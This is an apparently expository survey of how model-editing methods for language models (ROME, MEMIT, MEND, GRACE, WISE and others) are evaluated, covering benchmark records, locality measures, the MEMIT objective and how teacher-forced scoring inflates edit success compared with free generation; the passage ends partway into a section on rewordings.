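# Evaluating model editors: edit success, locality and the composition of edits

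## What a model editor does and what a test of it contains

Language models learn facts during training and store them in their weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Some of those facts are wrong, and others go out of date. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model trained in 2019 that still assigns a higher probability to Theresa May than to Boris Johnson as British prime minister. Retraining a large model to fix one such answer takes far too much computation. Model editing, also called knowledge editing, aims to change a few chosen answers with little computation and leave the others as they were.

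A model editor is a procedure that takes a trained model and an edit request and returns a model, or a system built around the model, with the requested behaviour. Because most editors need access to the weights, researchers test them mainly on open models, often with about 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

### Edit requests and edit scope

An edit request pairs an input with the answer the model should give after editing. *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* (Mazzia, Pedrani and colleagues, 2023) denotes this pair $(x_e, y_e)$, where the pre-edit model $f_0$ gives a different answer, so $f_0(x_e) \neq y_e$. Researchers who edit facts usually write the request as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Michael Jordan, plays the sport, baseball).

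An edit should change more than the model's answer to one exact wording. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, define the scope of an edit as the set of inputs whose true answer the edit affects. If the request makes Boris Johnson prime minister, the scope includes "Who is the UK PM?" and also "Where is Boris Johnson the PM?", whose answer is a country and not the answer given in the request. They call inputs of this second kind hard in-scope examples, because answering them correctly takes some reasoning. A hard out-of-scope example looks related to the edit, but the model's answer to it should not change. For example, an edit to the class of the ship USS Lawrence should not affect the model's answer about the class of USS Sumner.

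The scope of an edit is often unclear. If a model is edited to say that Michael Jordan plays baseball, it isn't obvious whether its answer about which team he won titles with should also change. Every benchmark replaces the full scope with a few sample questions inside and outside it, so how informative a score is depends on the questions chosen.

A test of a model editor measures three things. The first is whether the edited model gives the new answer to the edited question (edit success) and to rewordings of it (generalisation). The second is whether the model's other behaviour is preserved, which researchers measure as locality, the share of outside behaviour that stays the same, or as drawdown, the accuracy lost on other data. The third is whether several edits hold together, either applied in one batch or one after another. For this, the requests must be compatible. Meng, Sen Sharma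 and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, require that no two requests in a list give the same subject and relation different objects, so a batch cannot include both an edit that has Jordan playing baseball and one that has him playing soccer. For edits made in sequence, Mazzia and colleagues also recommend retesting the early edits on the final model, since a success rate measured just after each edit misses later forgetting.

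### One benchmark record, field by field

*The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduces the QAEdit benchmark. One QAEdit record is about Grete Stern's husband.

| Field | Content | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Edit prompt | To whom was Grete Stern married? | Input to the editor; asked again to measure edit success |
| Edit target | Horacio Coppola | The answer wanted after editing |
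| Subject | Grete Stern | Input that some editors need |
| Rephrased prompt | Who was the spouse of Grete Stern? | Measures generalisation |
| Locality prompt | When was the clock tower built in London? | Measures locality |
| Locality answer | 1859 | Reference answer for the locality prompt |

The edit prompts and targets come from three question-answering datasets (Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA). These have no subject field or rewordings, so Yang and colleagues used GPT-4 to extract the subject from each question and write the rephrased prompt. They took the locality questions from ZsRE, another editing dataset. The full benchmark has 19,249 records, but each model is tested only on the questions it got wrong before editing, which number 12,715 for Llama-2-7b-chat and 10,467 for Llama-3-8b.

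To run the record, a tester gives the editor the prompt, the target and, if needed, the subject, then gives the edited model the edit prompt, the rephrased prompt and the locality prompt. In a single-edit test, the tester then discards the edited model and starts the next record from the original. In a sequential test, the tester applies the next edit to the already edited model, so the Grete Stern edit has to hold after later edits too.

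The record omits some obvious questions. Marriage is mutual, so "To whom was Horacio Coppola married?" is clearly in scope, but the record doesn't include it. It also has no closely related question that is out of scope, such as one about somebody else's husband. The question about the clock tower has almost nothing to do with Grete Stern.

### How the measures accumulated

Researchers added the fields in that record over a few years. In *Editable Neural Networks*, Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues (2020) posed the problem of correcting an image classifier's or translation system's mistake on one sample without changing its behaviour on others. They measured how often the correction worked and how much overall test performance fell.

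In *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021) considered the success rate and the fall in performance insufficient for testing an editor. They kept both, computing the fall in performance as one minus the ratio of accuracy after the edit to accuracy before it, and added two more measures. Equivalence accuracy is the success rate on rewordings, and retain accuracy is the share of other inputs on which the edited model still gives its original prediction. Retain accuracy can reveal changes that the fall in performance misses. If a model gets 50 of 100 unrelated questions right, and an edit breaks ten of the right answers and fixes ten of the wrong ones, accuracy stays the same and the fall in performance is zero. But 20 answers have changed, so retain accuracy is 80%. De Cao and colleagues argued that retain accuracy matters to someone who has already tested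 a deployed model at length.

In 2021 Mitchell and colleagues averaged accuracy over the edited question and its rewordings and called the result "edit success", so the term is broader in their papers than in most others. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) added questions about neighbouring subjects and checks for repetitive text. By 2023 portability, which is whether the model can reason with the edited fact, had joined success, generalisation and locality as a fourth property. Yang and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Yao and colleagues for the full set. QAEdit deliberately leaves out portability.

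### Families of editor

The simplest editor is fine-tuning, or further training, on the edit request alone. The baseline that Mitchell and colleagues used in 2021 trains until the new answer is the most likely one, for at most 100 steps. Training on a single example tends to overfit, so the model learns the exact wording and its other answers are disturbed. One remedy is to limit how much the weights can change. De Cao and colleagues objected that a tiny change in weights can still change many outputs, and preferred to constrain the outputs. But on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, Mitchell and colleagues found that penalizing changed outputs reduced edit success on a text-generation task from 0.80 to 0.36, while reducing the rise in perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) only from 0.125 to 0.109.

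A learned editor is a second network, trained beforehand on many sample edits to turn a request into a good weight change. MEND, the editor in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, starts from the gradient, the direction in which ordinary fine-tuning would push each weight. For a $d \times d$ weight matrix, the gradient has $d^2$ entries, which is 100 million when $d$ is 10,000. The gradient for a single token, however, is a column of $d$ numbers times a row of $d$ numbers, so MEND's network only has to map 20,000 numbers to 20,000 adjusted ones, whose product gives the weight change. Its training loss rewards the new answer on a reworded question and penalises any shift in the model's output on a randomly drawn question. A trained MEND editor works only with the base model it was trained for.

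Locate-then-edit methods choose particular weight matrices and calculate the change directly. ROME, from Meng and colleagues, is the template. To locate a fact in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), they scrambled the model's input for the subject's name, then restored one internal state at a time to see which restorations brought back the right answer. The strongest early effect was in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name, and came mostly from the feed-forward blocks. These are the parts of each layer that process one token at a time.

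The second weight matrix in such a block, $W$, maps an input vector $k$ to an output vector $v = Wk$. Meng and colleagues treat $W$ as a store of key-value pairs, in which the key $k$ encodes the subject and the value $v$ encodes what the model recalls about it. All the pairs share the same weights, so writing one pair can disturb the rest.

To edit the Grete Stern fact, the method first averages the inputs that $W$ receives when short texts end in her name. That gives the key. It then searches for a value that, put in place of the block's output, makes the model answer "Horacio Coppola". What remains is to find a change $\Delta$ to the matrix that links the two. Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, show that ROME and its successor MEMIT pursue the same goal here. Put the new keys and values side by side as the columns of $K_E$ and $V_E$, and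 the keys to be left alone in $K_0$. MEMIT's objective is then

$$\min_{\Delta}\; \lVert (W+\Delta)K_E - V_E \rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda\,\lVert \Delta K_0 \rVert^2$$

The left-hand term is the error on the new pairs. The right-hand term is how much the output changes on the other keys, and $\lambda$ sets the price of that change. The solution has a closed form:

$$\Delta = (V_E - WK_E)\,K_E^{T}\,(\lambda K_0K_0^{T} + K_EK_E^{T})^{-1}$$

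A toy case shows the effect of $\lambda$. Suppose keys have two components, $K_0K_0^T$ is the identity matrix, and the only new key is $(2,0)$. Let $r$ be the gap between the wanted value and the current output at that key. The formula then reduces to $\Delta = r\,(2,0)/(\lambda+4)$. With $\lambda = 1$, the edit closes four fifths of the gap at the new key and shifts the output at another key, $(1,1)$, by two fifths of $r$. With $\lambda = 4$, those fractions fall to a half and a quarter. The output at a key orthogonal to the new one, such as $(0,1)$, doesn't change for any value of $\lambda$.

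Nobody has the full list of keys a model uses, so Meng and colleagues estimate an average from a sample of inputs to the layer and multiply it by $\lambda$. The preservation term then weighs as much as $\lambda$ ordinary keys. They give 15,000 as a typical value. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) uses 15,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for a LLaMA model, so the value is a tuning choice, and two papers that both report "MEMIT" may have used different trade-offs between writing and preserving.

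ROME edits one fact at a time and requires an exact fit, $(W+\Delta)k = v$, while MEMIT uses an approximate fit and can edit thousands of facts in one update. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers (layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J). When Gupta and colleagues made single edits with both methods, without spreading MEMIT's change across layers, both had a combined score of 92.34 on GPT-J. On Llama-2-7B, ROME scored 91.69 and MEMIT 90.86. Whether the fit is exact or approximate therefore seems to matter little for single edits.

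*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) projects the change onto directions at right angles to the keys in $K_0$, so that $\Delta K_0 = 0$. This removes the need to trade preservation against success for those keys. Fang and colleagues present this as a proof that answers about preserved knowledge stay unchanged. The proof covers the keys in the sample, typically from 100,000 Wikipedia facts, but it holds only approximately in practice, because they treat a direction as unused when its eigenvalue (roughly, how much the sampled keys use it) is below 0.01 rather than exactly zero. The proof does not protect keys that the sample fails to represent.

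Memory-based editors don't change the original weights. SERAC, from *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, stores a list of edit requests outside the model. A small classifier estimates the probability that a question falls within the scope of each stored edit. If the highest probability is at least 0.5, a separate small model answers using that edit; otherwise the original model answers. Other memory-based editors attach the memory to the network itself. *Transformer-Patcher* (2023) describes one that adds a neuron to the last layer to correct a mistake, and trains it to activate on the input that caused the mistake and stay inactive on irrelevant ones. GRACE and WISE, two of the six editors that Yang and colleagues tested, add memory modules.

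Prompting is simpler still, since it only places the new fact before the question and leaves the model unchanged. Mitchell and colleagues tested this in 2022 with a simplified SERAC that used the same classifier to retrieve the relevant edit but had the base model answer. On T5-large (770 million parameters), with ten edits stored, it scored 0.487 for edit success, compared with SERAC's 0.986. This is weak evidence against prompting in general, because a small question-answering model of that period had little training in following text placed before a question.

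### ZsRE and CounterFact

Two datasets carry most of the published comparisons, and they differ most in what they count as an unrelated question.

ZsRE began as a dataset for extracting relations from text by asking questions, and De Cao and colleagues adapted it for editing. Its rewordings come from back-translation, which means translating a question into another language and back. Researchers usually test locality with another question drawn at random. For example, one edit concerns whom the Sun Public License is named after, and the unrelated question is which continent Mount Whillans is on. The new answers vary between papers. In the MEND experiments they came from the top-ranked predictions of a small question-answering model, so many were false but plausible, whereas the MEMIT experiments used ZsRE to insert 10,000 correct facts.

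Meng and colleagues built CounterFact because they found ZsRE too easy a test. Each of its 21,919 records contains a false statement to edit into the model, which initially assigns it a low probability, along with two rewordings and ten neighbourhood prompts. The neighbourhood prompts are about other subjects with the same relation and the same original answer. For example, if the edit changes Pierre Curie's field of work from physics to medicine, a neighbourhood prompt might be about another physicist, such as Robert Millikan, whose field should stay physics. When MEND was used to make this edit to GPT-2 XL, the edited model generated text that put Millikan in medicine as well.

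Whether a test detects damage can depend on which questions it contains. Fine-tuning GPT-2 XL lowered its ZsRE specificity score only from 24.2 to 23.2, but lowered its score on CounterFact's neighbours from 78.1 to 40.4. Meng and colleagues attribute the difference to edits spilling over onto similar subjects, which randomly drawn questions seldom cover. The scoring probably contributes too. ZsRE specificity is plain accuracy, and a model that starts at 24% has few right answers to lose, whereas CounterFact only checks whether the old answer remains more probable than the new one. CounterFact's neighbours are other people and things, so if an edit to Pierre Curie's profession also corrupted his birthplace, the neighbourhood score would not register it. QAEdit's clock tower question comes from the ZsRE pool, so it is also unlikely to detect damage to similar subjects.

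### What the editor may touch and what the tester may see

"Black-box" can describe an editor that works without access to the model's weights or internal states, or a test that uses only the model's written answers. Papers often conflate the two, though either can occur without the other.

| | Tester reads only the text | Tester also reads output probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Editor changes the weights | ROME and MEMIT on QAEdit, where a language model judges the written answers | ROME on CounterFact, which compares the probabilities of the old and new answers |
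| Editor leaves the model closed | SERAC on question answering, scored by exact match | SERAC on dialogue, where drawdown compares probability distributions |

Applying a SERAC edit requires less access to the model than running SERAC's dialogue test. Mitchell and colleagues describe SERAC as treating the base model as a black box. This is fair for the editor, since they moved one trained SERAC editor between T5 models of different sizes with nearly the same results. But their dialogue test needs the probabilities that both the original and the edited system assign to possible replies. An outsider who can only type questions and read replies could apply the edit but could not reproduce that score. The same outsider could not compute CounterFact's scores as Meng and colleagues define them, but could ask the model all three Grete Stern questions and read its answers.

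## Scoring whether the edited answer appears

Researchers measure edit success by asking the edited model the edited question and checking for the new answer. They check in several ways, and the same edited model can score 100% by one of them and 0% by another.

### Four scores worked on one edit

Suppose the original model in the Grete Stern example answered "Man Ray", and the edit is meant to change this to "Horacio Coppola", which the model handles as four tokens (Hor, acio, Copp, ola). Suppose also, with invented numbers, that the edited model gives "Horacio Coppola" a probability of 0.02, "Man Ray" 0.01, and a third answer, "Pablo Neruda", 0.6.

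These probabilities are products. If $x$ is the question and $y = (y_1, \dots, y_n)$ is an answer of $n$ tokens, the model's probability for the whole answer is

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

For "Horacio Coppola" the factors might be 0.025, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.95, which multiply to about 0.02. The product is low almost entirely because of the first token. Each score below is for a single edit, and papers report the mean over all edits. The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

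The probability comparison checks whether the new answer is likelier than the old one:

$$S_{\text{prob}} = \mathbb{1}\big[\,p(y^{\text{new}} \mid x) > p(y^{\text{old}} \mid x)\,\big]$$

Since 0.02 is greater than 0.01, the edit counts as a success, although the model would almost certainly not answer "Horacio Coppola". The comparison ignores all other possible answers. Length can also distort it. Each extra token multiplies an answer's probability by another factor below 1, so a six-token new answer is at a disadvantage against a one-token old answer unless the tester corrects for length. In *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, Jung, Son and Lim (2026) still define the goal of a single edit as making the new answer more probable than the original one, though they test their editor in other ways.

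In 2021 Mitchell and colleagues set a stricter condition, that the target be the most probable of all answers: $\arg\max_{y'} p(y' \mid x) = y$. "Horacio Coppola" fails this, since "Pablo Neruda" is thirty times likelier. Nobody can list every possible answer, but a tester can check which token is most probable at each position. Token match under teacher forcing does so with the correct earlier tokens already in place:

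$$S_{\text{TF}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\Big[\arg\max_{t}\; p(t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}) = y_i\Big]$$

Given only the question, the model's top token is "Pablo" instead of the correct "Hor". The tester supplies "Hor" anyway, and the model correctly predicts "acio". After "Horacio", it correctly predicts "Copp" and then "ola". Three of the four tokens match, so the score is 75%.

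In free generation the model continues from its own tokens until some stopping rule ends the text. Call the result $\hat{y}$. Exact match requires the whole text to equal the target:

$$S_{\text{EM}} = \mathbb{1}[\hat{y} = y]$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is "Pablo Neruda" and the score is zero. An LLM judge replaces the equality test with a second language model $J$, which reads the question, the target and the output and returns 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect:

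$$S_{\text{judge}} = J(x, y, \hat{y})$$

A competent judge also gives zero. The table adds three other outputs the edited model might have produced, assuming that the new answer is more likely than the old one in every case.

| Text the edited model writes | Probability comparison | Token match, teacher forcing | Exact match | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pablo Neruda | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Horacio Coppola | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
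| She was married to Horacio Coppola | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 1 |
| Horacio Coppola Horacio Coppola Horacio Coppola | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 or 1, depending on the judge's instructions |

Token match gives both "Pablo Neruda" and a correct full sentence 0.75, because each differs from the target only in its first token. Exact match rejects both. A judge can tell them apart, but whether it accepts the repeated name depends on the tester's instructions.

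### What teacher forcing gives away

Teacher forcing is a standard way to train language models, but when used as a test, it leaks the answer's content and length to the model.

The content leaks because the tester supplies each correct token before asking for the next. Given "Hor", even an unedited model would probably continue with "acio". Yang and colleagues illustrate this with the question of who wrote the song "If I Were a Boy", for which the target is "BC Jean and Toby Gad". With teacher forcing, the model's top choices are "Beyoncé Jean is Toby Gad", which matches three tokens out of five. Without it, the same model writes "Beyoncé is the writer".

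The test leaks the target's length because it has exactly as many positions as the target has tokens, so it leaves out anything the model would have written afterwards.

If a model gets a perfect score under teacher forcing and always writes its top token, it will reproduce the whole target. Its first token is the one the tester would have supplied, so it predicts the second from the same text either way, and the same is true of each later token. Partial credit still inflates the scores of imperfect answers, and the test doesn't cover what the model would write after the target, so an answer can score perfectly even if that later text has faults.

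The training loss also helps explain the high scores. The usual loss for an edit is $-\log p(y \mid x)$, which by the product formula is a sum over tokens, each conditioned on the correct earlier tokens. An editor that minimises this loss directly is therefore trained on the same task it is tested on. FT-M, the fine-tuning editor in the Mirage study, does this on the answer tokens only, and it scores 1.000 under teacher forcing on every model and dataset.

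Yang and colleagues found teacher forcing in the published code of ROME and of IKE, an editor that works through prompting, and argue that later researchers adopted it without noticing. EasyEdit, a software library for running and scoring editors, also used it, and now offers free generation too.

### Single edits under the usual and the realistic protocol

*The Mirage of Model Editing* compares two complete evaluation protocols. In the usual protocol, which Yang and colleagues call synthetic evaluation, the tester gives the model only the question, applies teacher forcing, stops at the target's length and reports the share of tokens that match the target. In the realistic protocol, which they call WILD, the tester puts a short instruction before the question and lets the model generate freely until a stop token, such as a full stop, a line break or an end-of-text marker. GPT-4o-mini then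 judges whether the answer is correct.

They ran six editors (FT-M, MEND, ROME, MEMIT, GRACE and WISE) on three models in single-edit tests. They used a corrected variant of ROME because the original computes its keys inconsistently. MEND doesn't work with the architecture of Llama-3-8b, which leaves 17 combinations of editor and model. They tested each model only on the QAEdit questions it had got wrong before editing. The table shows edit success on QAEdit under the usual protocol and then under the realistic one.

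| Editor | Llama-2-7b-chat | Mistral-7b | Llama-3-8b |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 1.000 → 0.611 | 1.000 → 0.562 | 1.000 → 0.560 |
| MEND | 0.942 → 0.333 | 0.903 → 0.544 | not run |
| ROME | 0.955 → 0.585 | 0.845 → 0.555 | 0.987 → 0.691 |
| MEMIT | 0.929 → 0.552 | 0.850 → 0.563 | 0.967 → 0.649 |
| GRACE | 0.983 → 0.012 | 0.991 → 0.018 | 0.999 → 0.018 |
| WISE | 0.998 → 0.216 | 0.979 → 0.024 | 0.910 → 0.121 |

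The average over the 17 combinations falls from 0.956 to 0.389. (The paper's abstract gives 96.8% and 38.5%, which are the averages for Llama-2-7b-chat alone.)

QAEdit's questions come from ordinary question answering, which might make it harder than the older datasets. To check, Yang and colleagues ran both protocols on 10,000 records each from ZsRE and CounterFact. Under the usual protocol, the averages are almost level, at 0.956 on ZsRE, 0.965 on CounterFact and 0.956 on QAEdit. Under the realistic protocol, they are 0.438, 0.557 and 0.389. QAEdit is therefore somewhat harder, by 5 points compared with ZsRE and 17 compared with CounterFact, but changing the protocol lowers the averages by 41 to 57 points on the same questions.

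The drop also varies widely between editors. On Llama-2-7b-chat, all six editors score within about seven points of each other under the usual protocol, with WISE and GRACE near the top. Under the realistic protocol, those two come last and the much simpler FT-M comes first. Someone who chose an editor for that model by its published score could easily have picked one whose edited model almost never gives the new answer in use.

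### Changing one part of the protocol at a time

The two protocols differ in the input, how the model generates, where the tester cuts off the output, and the metric. To separate the effects of these differences, Yang and colleagues took 3,000 random QAEdit items and varied the four parts one at a time on Llama-3-8b. Their comparisons can be arranged in sequence, with each row keeping the changes from the rows above it.

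| Protocol | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual protocol | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.965 | 0.998 | 0.908 |
| Instruction before the question | 0.937 | 0.930 | 0.907 | 0.412 | 0.838 |
| Free generation, cut at target length | 0.800 | 0.851 | 0.786 | 0.036 | 0.592 |
| LLM judge as the metric | 0.751 | 0.783 | 0.704 | 0.003 | 0.482 |
| Output ends at the model's own stop token | 0.528 | 0.556 | 0.529 | 0.000 | 0.108 |

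For every editor except GRACE, the last change lowers the score the most. ROME loses between 5 and 8 points at each of the first three changes and 23 at the last. Truncation has an even larger effect without the instruction. When the model gets only the question, the judge accepts 95.4% of ROME's answers if the tester cuts the output at the target's length, but 47.8% if the output runs to a stop token. FT-M falls from 100.0% to 20.2% under the same change.

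The edited models often give the target and then keep writing. Asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one repeated "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over. Another, whose target was "Mary Kom", added an irrelevant remark about her being the first woman boxer to qualify for the Olympics. A third was asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, with the target "April 1st", and wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". Cutting each of these outputs to the target's length leaves an answer that matches the target exactly.

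This happens partly because the training loss rewards only the tokens of the target, so it doesn't reward stopping unless the target includes an end marker. Yang and colleagues suggest that editors might learn when to stop from the model's uncertainty about the next token, but leave that to future work.

The instruction is a line asking the model to answer the question, followed by the question and answer labelled "Q" and "A". When the tester cuts the output at the target's length, adding the instruction lowers ROME's judged score from 0.954 to 0.783, because the edit was made on the bare question and doesn't fully carry over. When the model has to stop by itself, adding the instruction raises ROME's score from 0.478 to 0.556 and FT-M's from 0.202 to 0.528, because the format makes short answers more likely. The four parts therefore interact, so the size of each effect depends on the order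 of the changes.

Yang and colleagues attribute the low scores of both GRACE and WISE mainly to wrong text that follows a correct answer. That fits WISE, which drops from 0.482 to 0.108 when the stopping rule changes, but GRACE is already at 0.003 before that change, so it hardly ever produces the target with the instruction in place. Fang, Xie and Ran (2026) explain in *HoReN* that GRACE compares internal states at one layer and applies a stored edit only when the new input's state falls within a fixed radius of the stored one. This design suggests a reason for the low score: an instruction in front of the question can push the state outside that radius, leaving the original model to answer, and QAEdit contains only questions that model has already got wrong.

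If that explanation is right, the edit is mostly inactive in GRACE's second row, yet the model still matches 41% of the target tokens when the tester supplies the earlier ones. In free generation, the judge accepts 0.3% of its answers. A teacher-forced score of 0.4 may therefore mean that the edit has had almost no effect, so a paper that reports such scores should give the unedited model's score next to them.

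The final scores in the controlled study don't match those in the main experiment. ROME on Llama-3-8b scores 0.556 in the controlled study and 0.691 in the main experiment, and MEMIT scores 0.529 and 0.649. With 3,000 random items, chance should shift a score by about two points at most, so the runs must have differed in some other way. Comparisons within the controlled study are still informative because they use the same items, but its scores aren't directly comparable with those in the main table.

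### How much the judge can be trusted

The largest effect in the study depends on how a judge, GPT-4o-mini, grades text that continues past the target. Yang and colleagues adapted the grading prompt from earlier work on short factual questions. The prompt includes examples in which the target is Barack Obama's children. The judge should accept "sasha and malia obama" and a full sentence with both names. It should reject "Malia" alone, a list that adds a third name, and the two names repeated three times.

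Counting repetition as a failure is a choice, and it lowers the scores. Someone who asks who won the first physics prize and gets "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" several times over has still received the right answer, even if the model looks broken. The paper doesn't break the failures down into repetition, irrelevant text and false statements, so we can't tell how much a more lenient rule would raise the realistic scores. The two truncation results give a rough range for ROME. With the bare question, a user who reads only the first few words would be satisfied about 95% of the time, and one who needs the whole reply to be clean about 48% of the time. With the instruction, these figures are 78% and 56%.

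Yang and colleagues chose an LLM judge partly because such judges tend to agree with people, but they report no comparison with human graders on their own data. Scoring the same outputs by exact match, with every output cut at the target's length, provides a partial check. With the instruction, the judge and exact match give similar scores: 0.751 and 0.718 for FT-M, 0.482 and 0.460 for WISE, and less than a point apart for ROME and MEMIT. With the bare question, the scores differ more, with 0.954 and 0.903 for ROME and 0.992 and 0.900 for GRACE. GRACE's exact-match score is oddly low given that 99.6% of its tokens match. For a tenth of the answers to fail on so few wrong tokens, the failing answers would need to be about 25 tokens long. QAEdit's targets are mostly short names and dates, so the exact-match test may have rejected some answers for reasons other than wrong tokens.

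This check covers only the easy cases, since an output cut to the length of the target either matches it or doesn't, which leaves a judge little room for error. Longer outputs are harder because the judge must decide whether an added remark contradicts the target, and the paper reports no second measurement for them. It proposes exact match as a metric that takes less compute for the realistic protocol, but on untruncated text exact match would be stricter than the judge because it also marks correct full-sentence answers as wrong.

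Many recent datasets instead use string matching, which accepts any output that contains the target. This allows correct answers written as full sentences, which exact match rejects, but it would also accept "She was never married to Horacio Coppola". Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025), in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, checked string matching by hand and found that it tends to produce false positives.

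The Mirage study also leaves out editors that work by placing the new fact in the prompt. Yang and colleagues concede that these may do better on question answering, but say they wanted to re-examine common practice rather than promote one approach. Their models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and they describe the study as an existence proof rather than a survey of all editors and models. A larger model might handle the instruction better or stop more reliably after an edit, but the study provides no evidence either way. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) reports that editors can score well by mimicking the target text, so a correct free answer does not settle whether the edit replaced the old belief.

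### Scoring edits to code by running it

All these scores assume a short target, but many useful edits don't have one. *ScEdit* (2025) extends evaluation from "what" questions to "how" questions, whose answers are procedures, and scores answers at both the token and text level. Every editor it tested scored lower on the established metrics and did poorly on the text-level ones. When the answer is code, evaluators can also run it.

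Chhetri, Siddique and Farooq (2025), in *Understanding Robustness of Model Editing in Code LLMs*, did this for changes to an API, the set of functions that a software library offers to programmers. Libraries often withdraw functions. The data-analysis library pandas, for example, deprecated about 200 between versions 1.0 and 1.5, and programmers had to move from `DataFrame.append()` to `pandas.concat()`. A model trained before such a change keeps suggesting the old call.

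A real API change makes a poor test because some models may have seen the new function in training and others not, so an apparent success could come from memory rather than the edit. Chhetri and colleagues therefore invented API changes that no model could have seen, and built them into programming tasks from two standard collections, HumanEval and MBPP. They added the new functions to a Python sandbox and removed the old ones, so that code calling an old function would fail. They applied five editors (constrained fine-tuning, GRACE, MEMIT, ROME and PMET, a relative of MEMIT) to CodeLlama-7B, CodeQwen1.5-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B.

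They scored each generated program at three levels: whether it compiles, whether it passes at least one test, and whether it passes all of them. They also let the model try more than once. The measure pass@$k$ is the share of tasks for which at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $q$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - q)^k$$

With $q = 0.1$, pass@1 is 10%, pass@3 is 27% and pass@5 is 41%, so a score at $k = 5$ can look respectable even though a user who asks once will usually get a broken program.

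Running the code removes the need for a judge, but passing the tests doesn't show that the edit worked. Suppose an edit is meant to make the model join two tables using a new function instead of an old one. One program calls the new function correctly and passes. Another calls it with the wrong arguments and fails. A third passes by joining the tables row by row in a loop, without calling either function, which the original model could also have done. Chhetri and colleagues therefore sorted the programs into correct adoptions, faulty adoptions and workarounds.

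Most of the programs that passed were workarounds. Correct adoption occurred in only about 6% of cases, and faulty adoption was much more frequent. A workaround may satisfy someone who just needs working code, but it doesn't help a team that edited the model so that its suggestions would use the new API. The pass rate alone would not have shown that most of the passing programs were workarounds.

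Single edits also damaged the code. The share of programs that compile fell by up to 86 percentage points, and functional correctness fell by 45 points even in the best-performing setting. Extra attempts recovered only 8 to 10 points. Models edited with ROME, MEMIT or PMET often failed to use the new function, or produced syntax errors and imports that didn't resolve. Fine-tuning and GRACE kept more of the code compilable, but many of the resulting programs passed only some of the tests.

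GRACE was the only editor that contributed substantially to correct adoption, which is surprising because its scores on QAEdit were under 2%. The difference in inputs may be part of the explanation. The code study measures edit success on tasks already seen in editing, so a lookup by internal state has a good chance of finding the stored edit, whereas the realistic protocol on QAEdit puts an instruction before the question. The two studies also use different models, tasks and metrics, so their percentages can't be compared directly. Both show that an editor can look successful by one measure even though the requested change rarely appears in use.

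### Protocols in papers from 2026

The criticism has changed practice in at least some places. Jung and colleagues report teacher forcing and free generation next to each other for GLIME, their own editor, and six others, and they cite the Mirage study as the reason. Their edits accumulate in one model and they test at the end, so the numbers include forgetting as well as the effect of the protocol. Still, each pair of scores comes from the same edited model. These are the results for edit success on a corrected version of MQuAKE, a dataset for questions that combine several facts:

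| Model and editor | Teacher forcing | Free generation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, AlphaEdit | 0.912 | 0.604 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, GLIME | 0.937 | 0.830 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AlphaEdit | 0.986 | 0.201 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GLIME | 0.958 | 0.772 |

On the Qwen model, AlphaEdit leads by three points under teacher forcing but trails by 57 points in free generation. The gap between the two kinds of score ranges from 11 to 79 points across these four rows, so no fixed correction could convert one into the other.

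In a few of Jung and colleagues' results, free generation scores higher than teacher forcing. A fine-tuning editor on the Qwen model gets 0.057 under teacher forcing and 0.140 in free generation. Exact match could not produce this result if the prompt were the same and the model always wrote its top token, because any answer that reproduces the target exactly also scores 1 under teacher forcing. Jung and colleagues use string matching in their main results, and probably accept a target that appears later in the output. This would make their free-generation scores more lenient than exact match and expose them to the false positives that Pohl and colleagues found. They add an LLM judge as a supplementary check.

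In the *HoReN* paper, Fang and colleagues stay closer to the older practice. They report reliability "following prior work", which includes WISE, and Yang and colleagues list WISE's evaluation among those that inherited teacher forcing. The HoReN scores are consistent with teacher forcing. GRACE gets 0.99 for edit success on ZsRE with Llama-3-8B, close to the 0.999 that Yang and colleagues obtained for single edits under the usual protocol and far from the 0.036 they obtained under the realistic one. But GRACE would also get about 0.99 with a bare question and free generation cut at the target's length, so this score alone doesn't prove that teacher forcing was used.

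In either case, results for the same editor no longer match across papers. For AlphaEdit on ZsRE with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the *HoReN* paper reports an edit success of 0.97 after 1,000 edits. Jung and colleagues report 0.882 with teacher forcing and 0.538 in free generation, both after 743 edits.

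## Testing rewordings and consequences of an edit

People ask the same question in many ways, so an edit that works only on the exact wording used to make it is of little use. Testers also give the edited model rewordings of the question, and some ask it about other facts that should change because of the edit.

### Rewording the question

The generalisation score of an edit is the average score on its rewordings. Let $R$ be the set of rewordings of the edited question, $y_e$ the new answer, and $S$ any of the scores for a single answer, such as exact match or an LLM judge's verdict. Then

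$$G = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{x' \in R} S(x', y_e)$$

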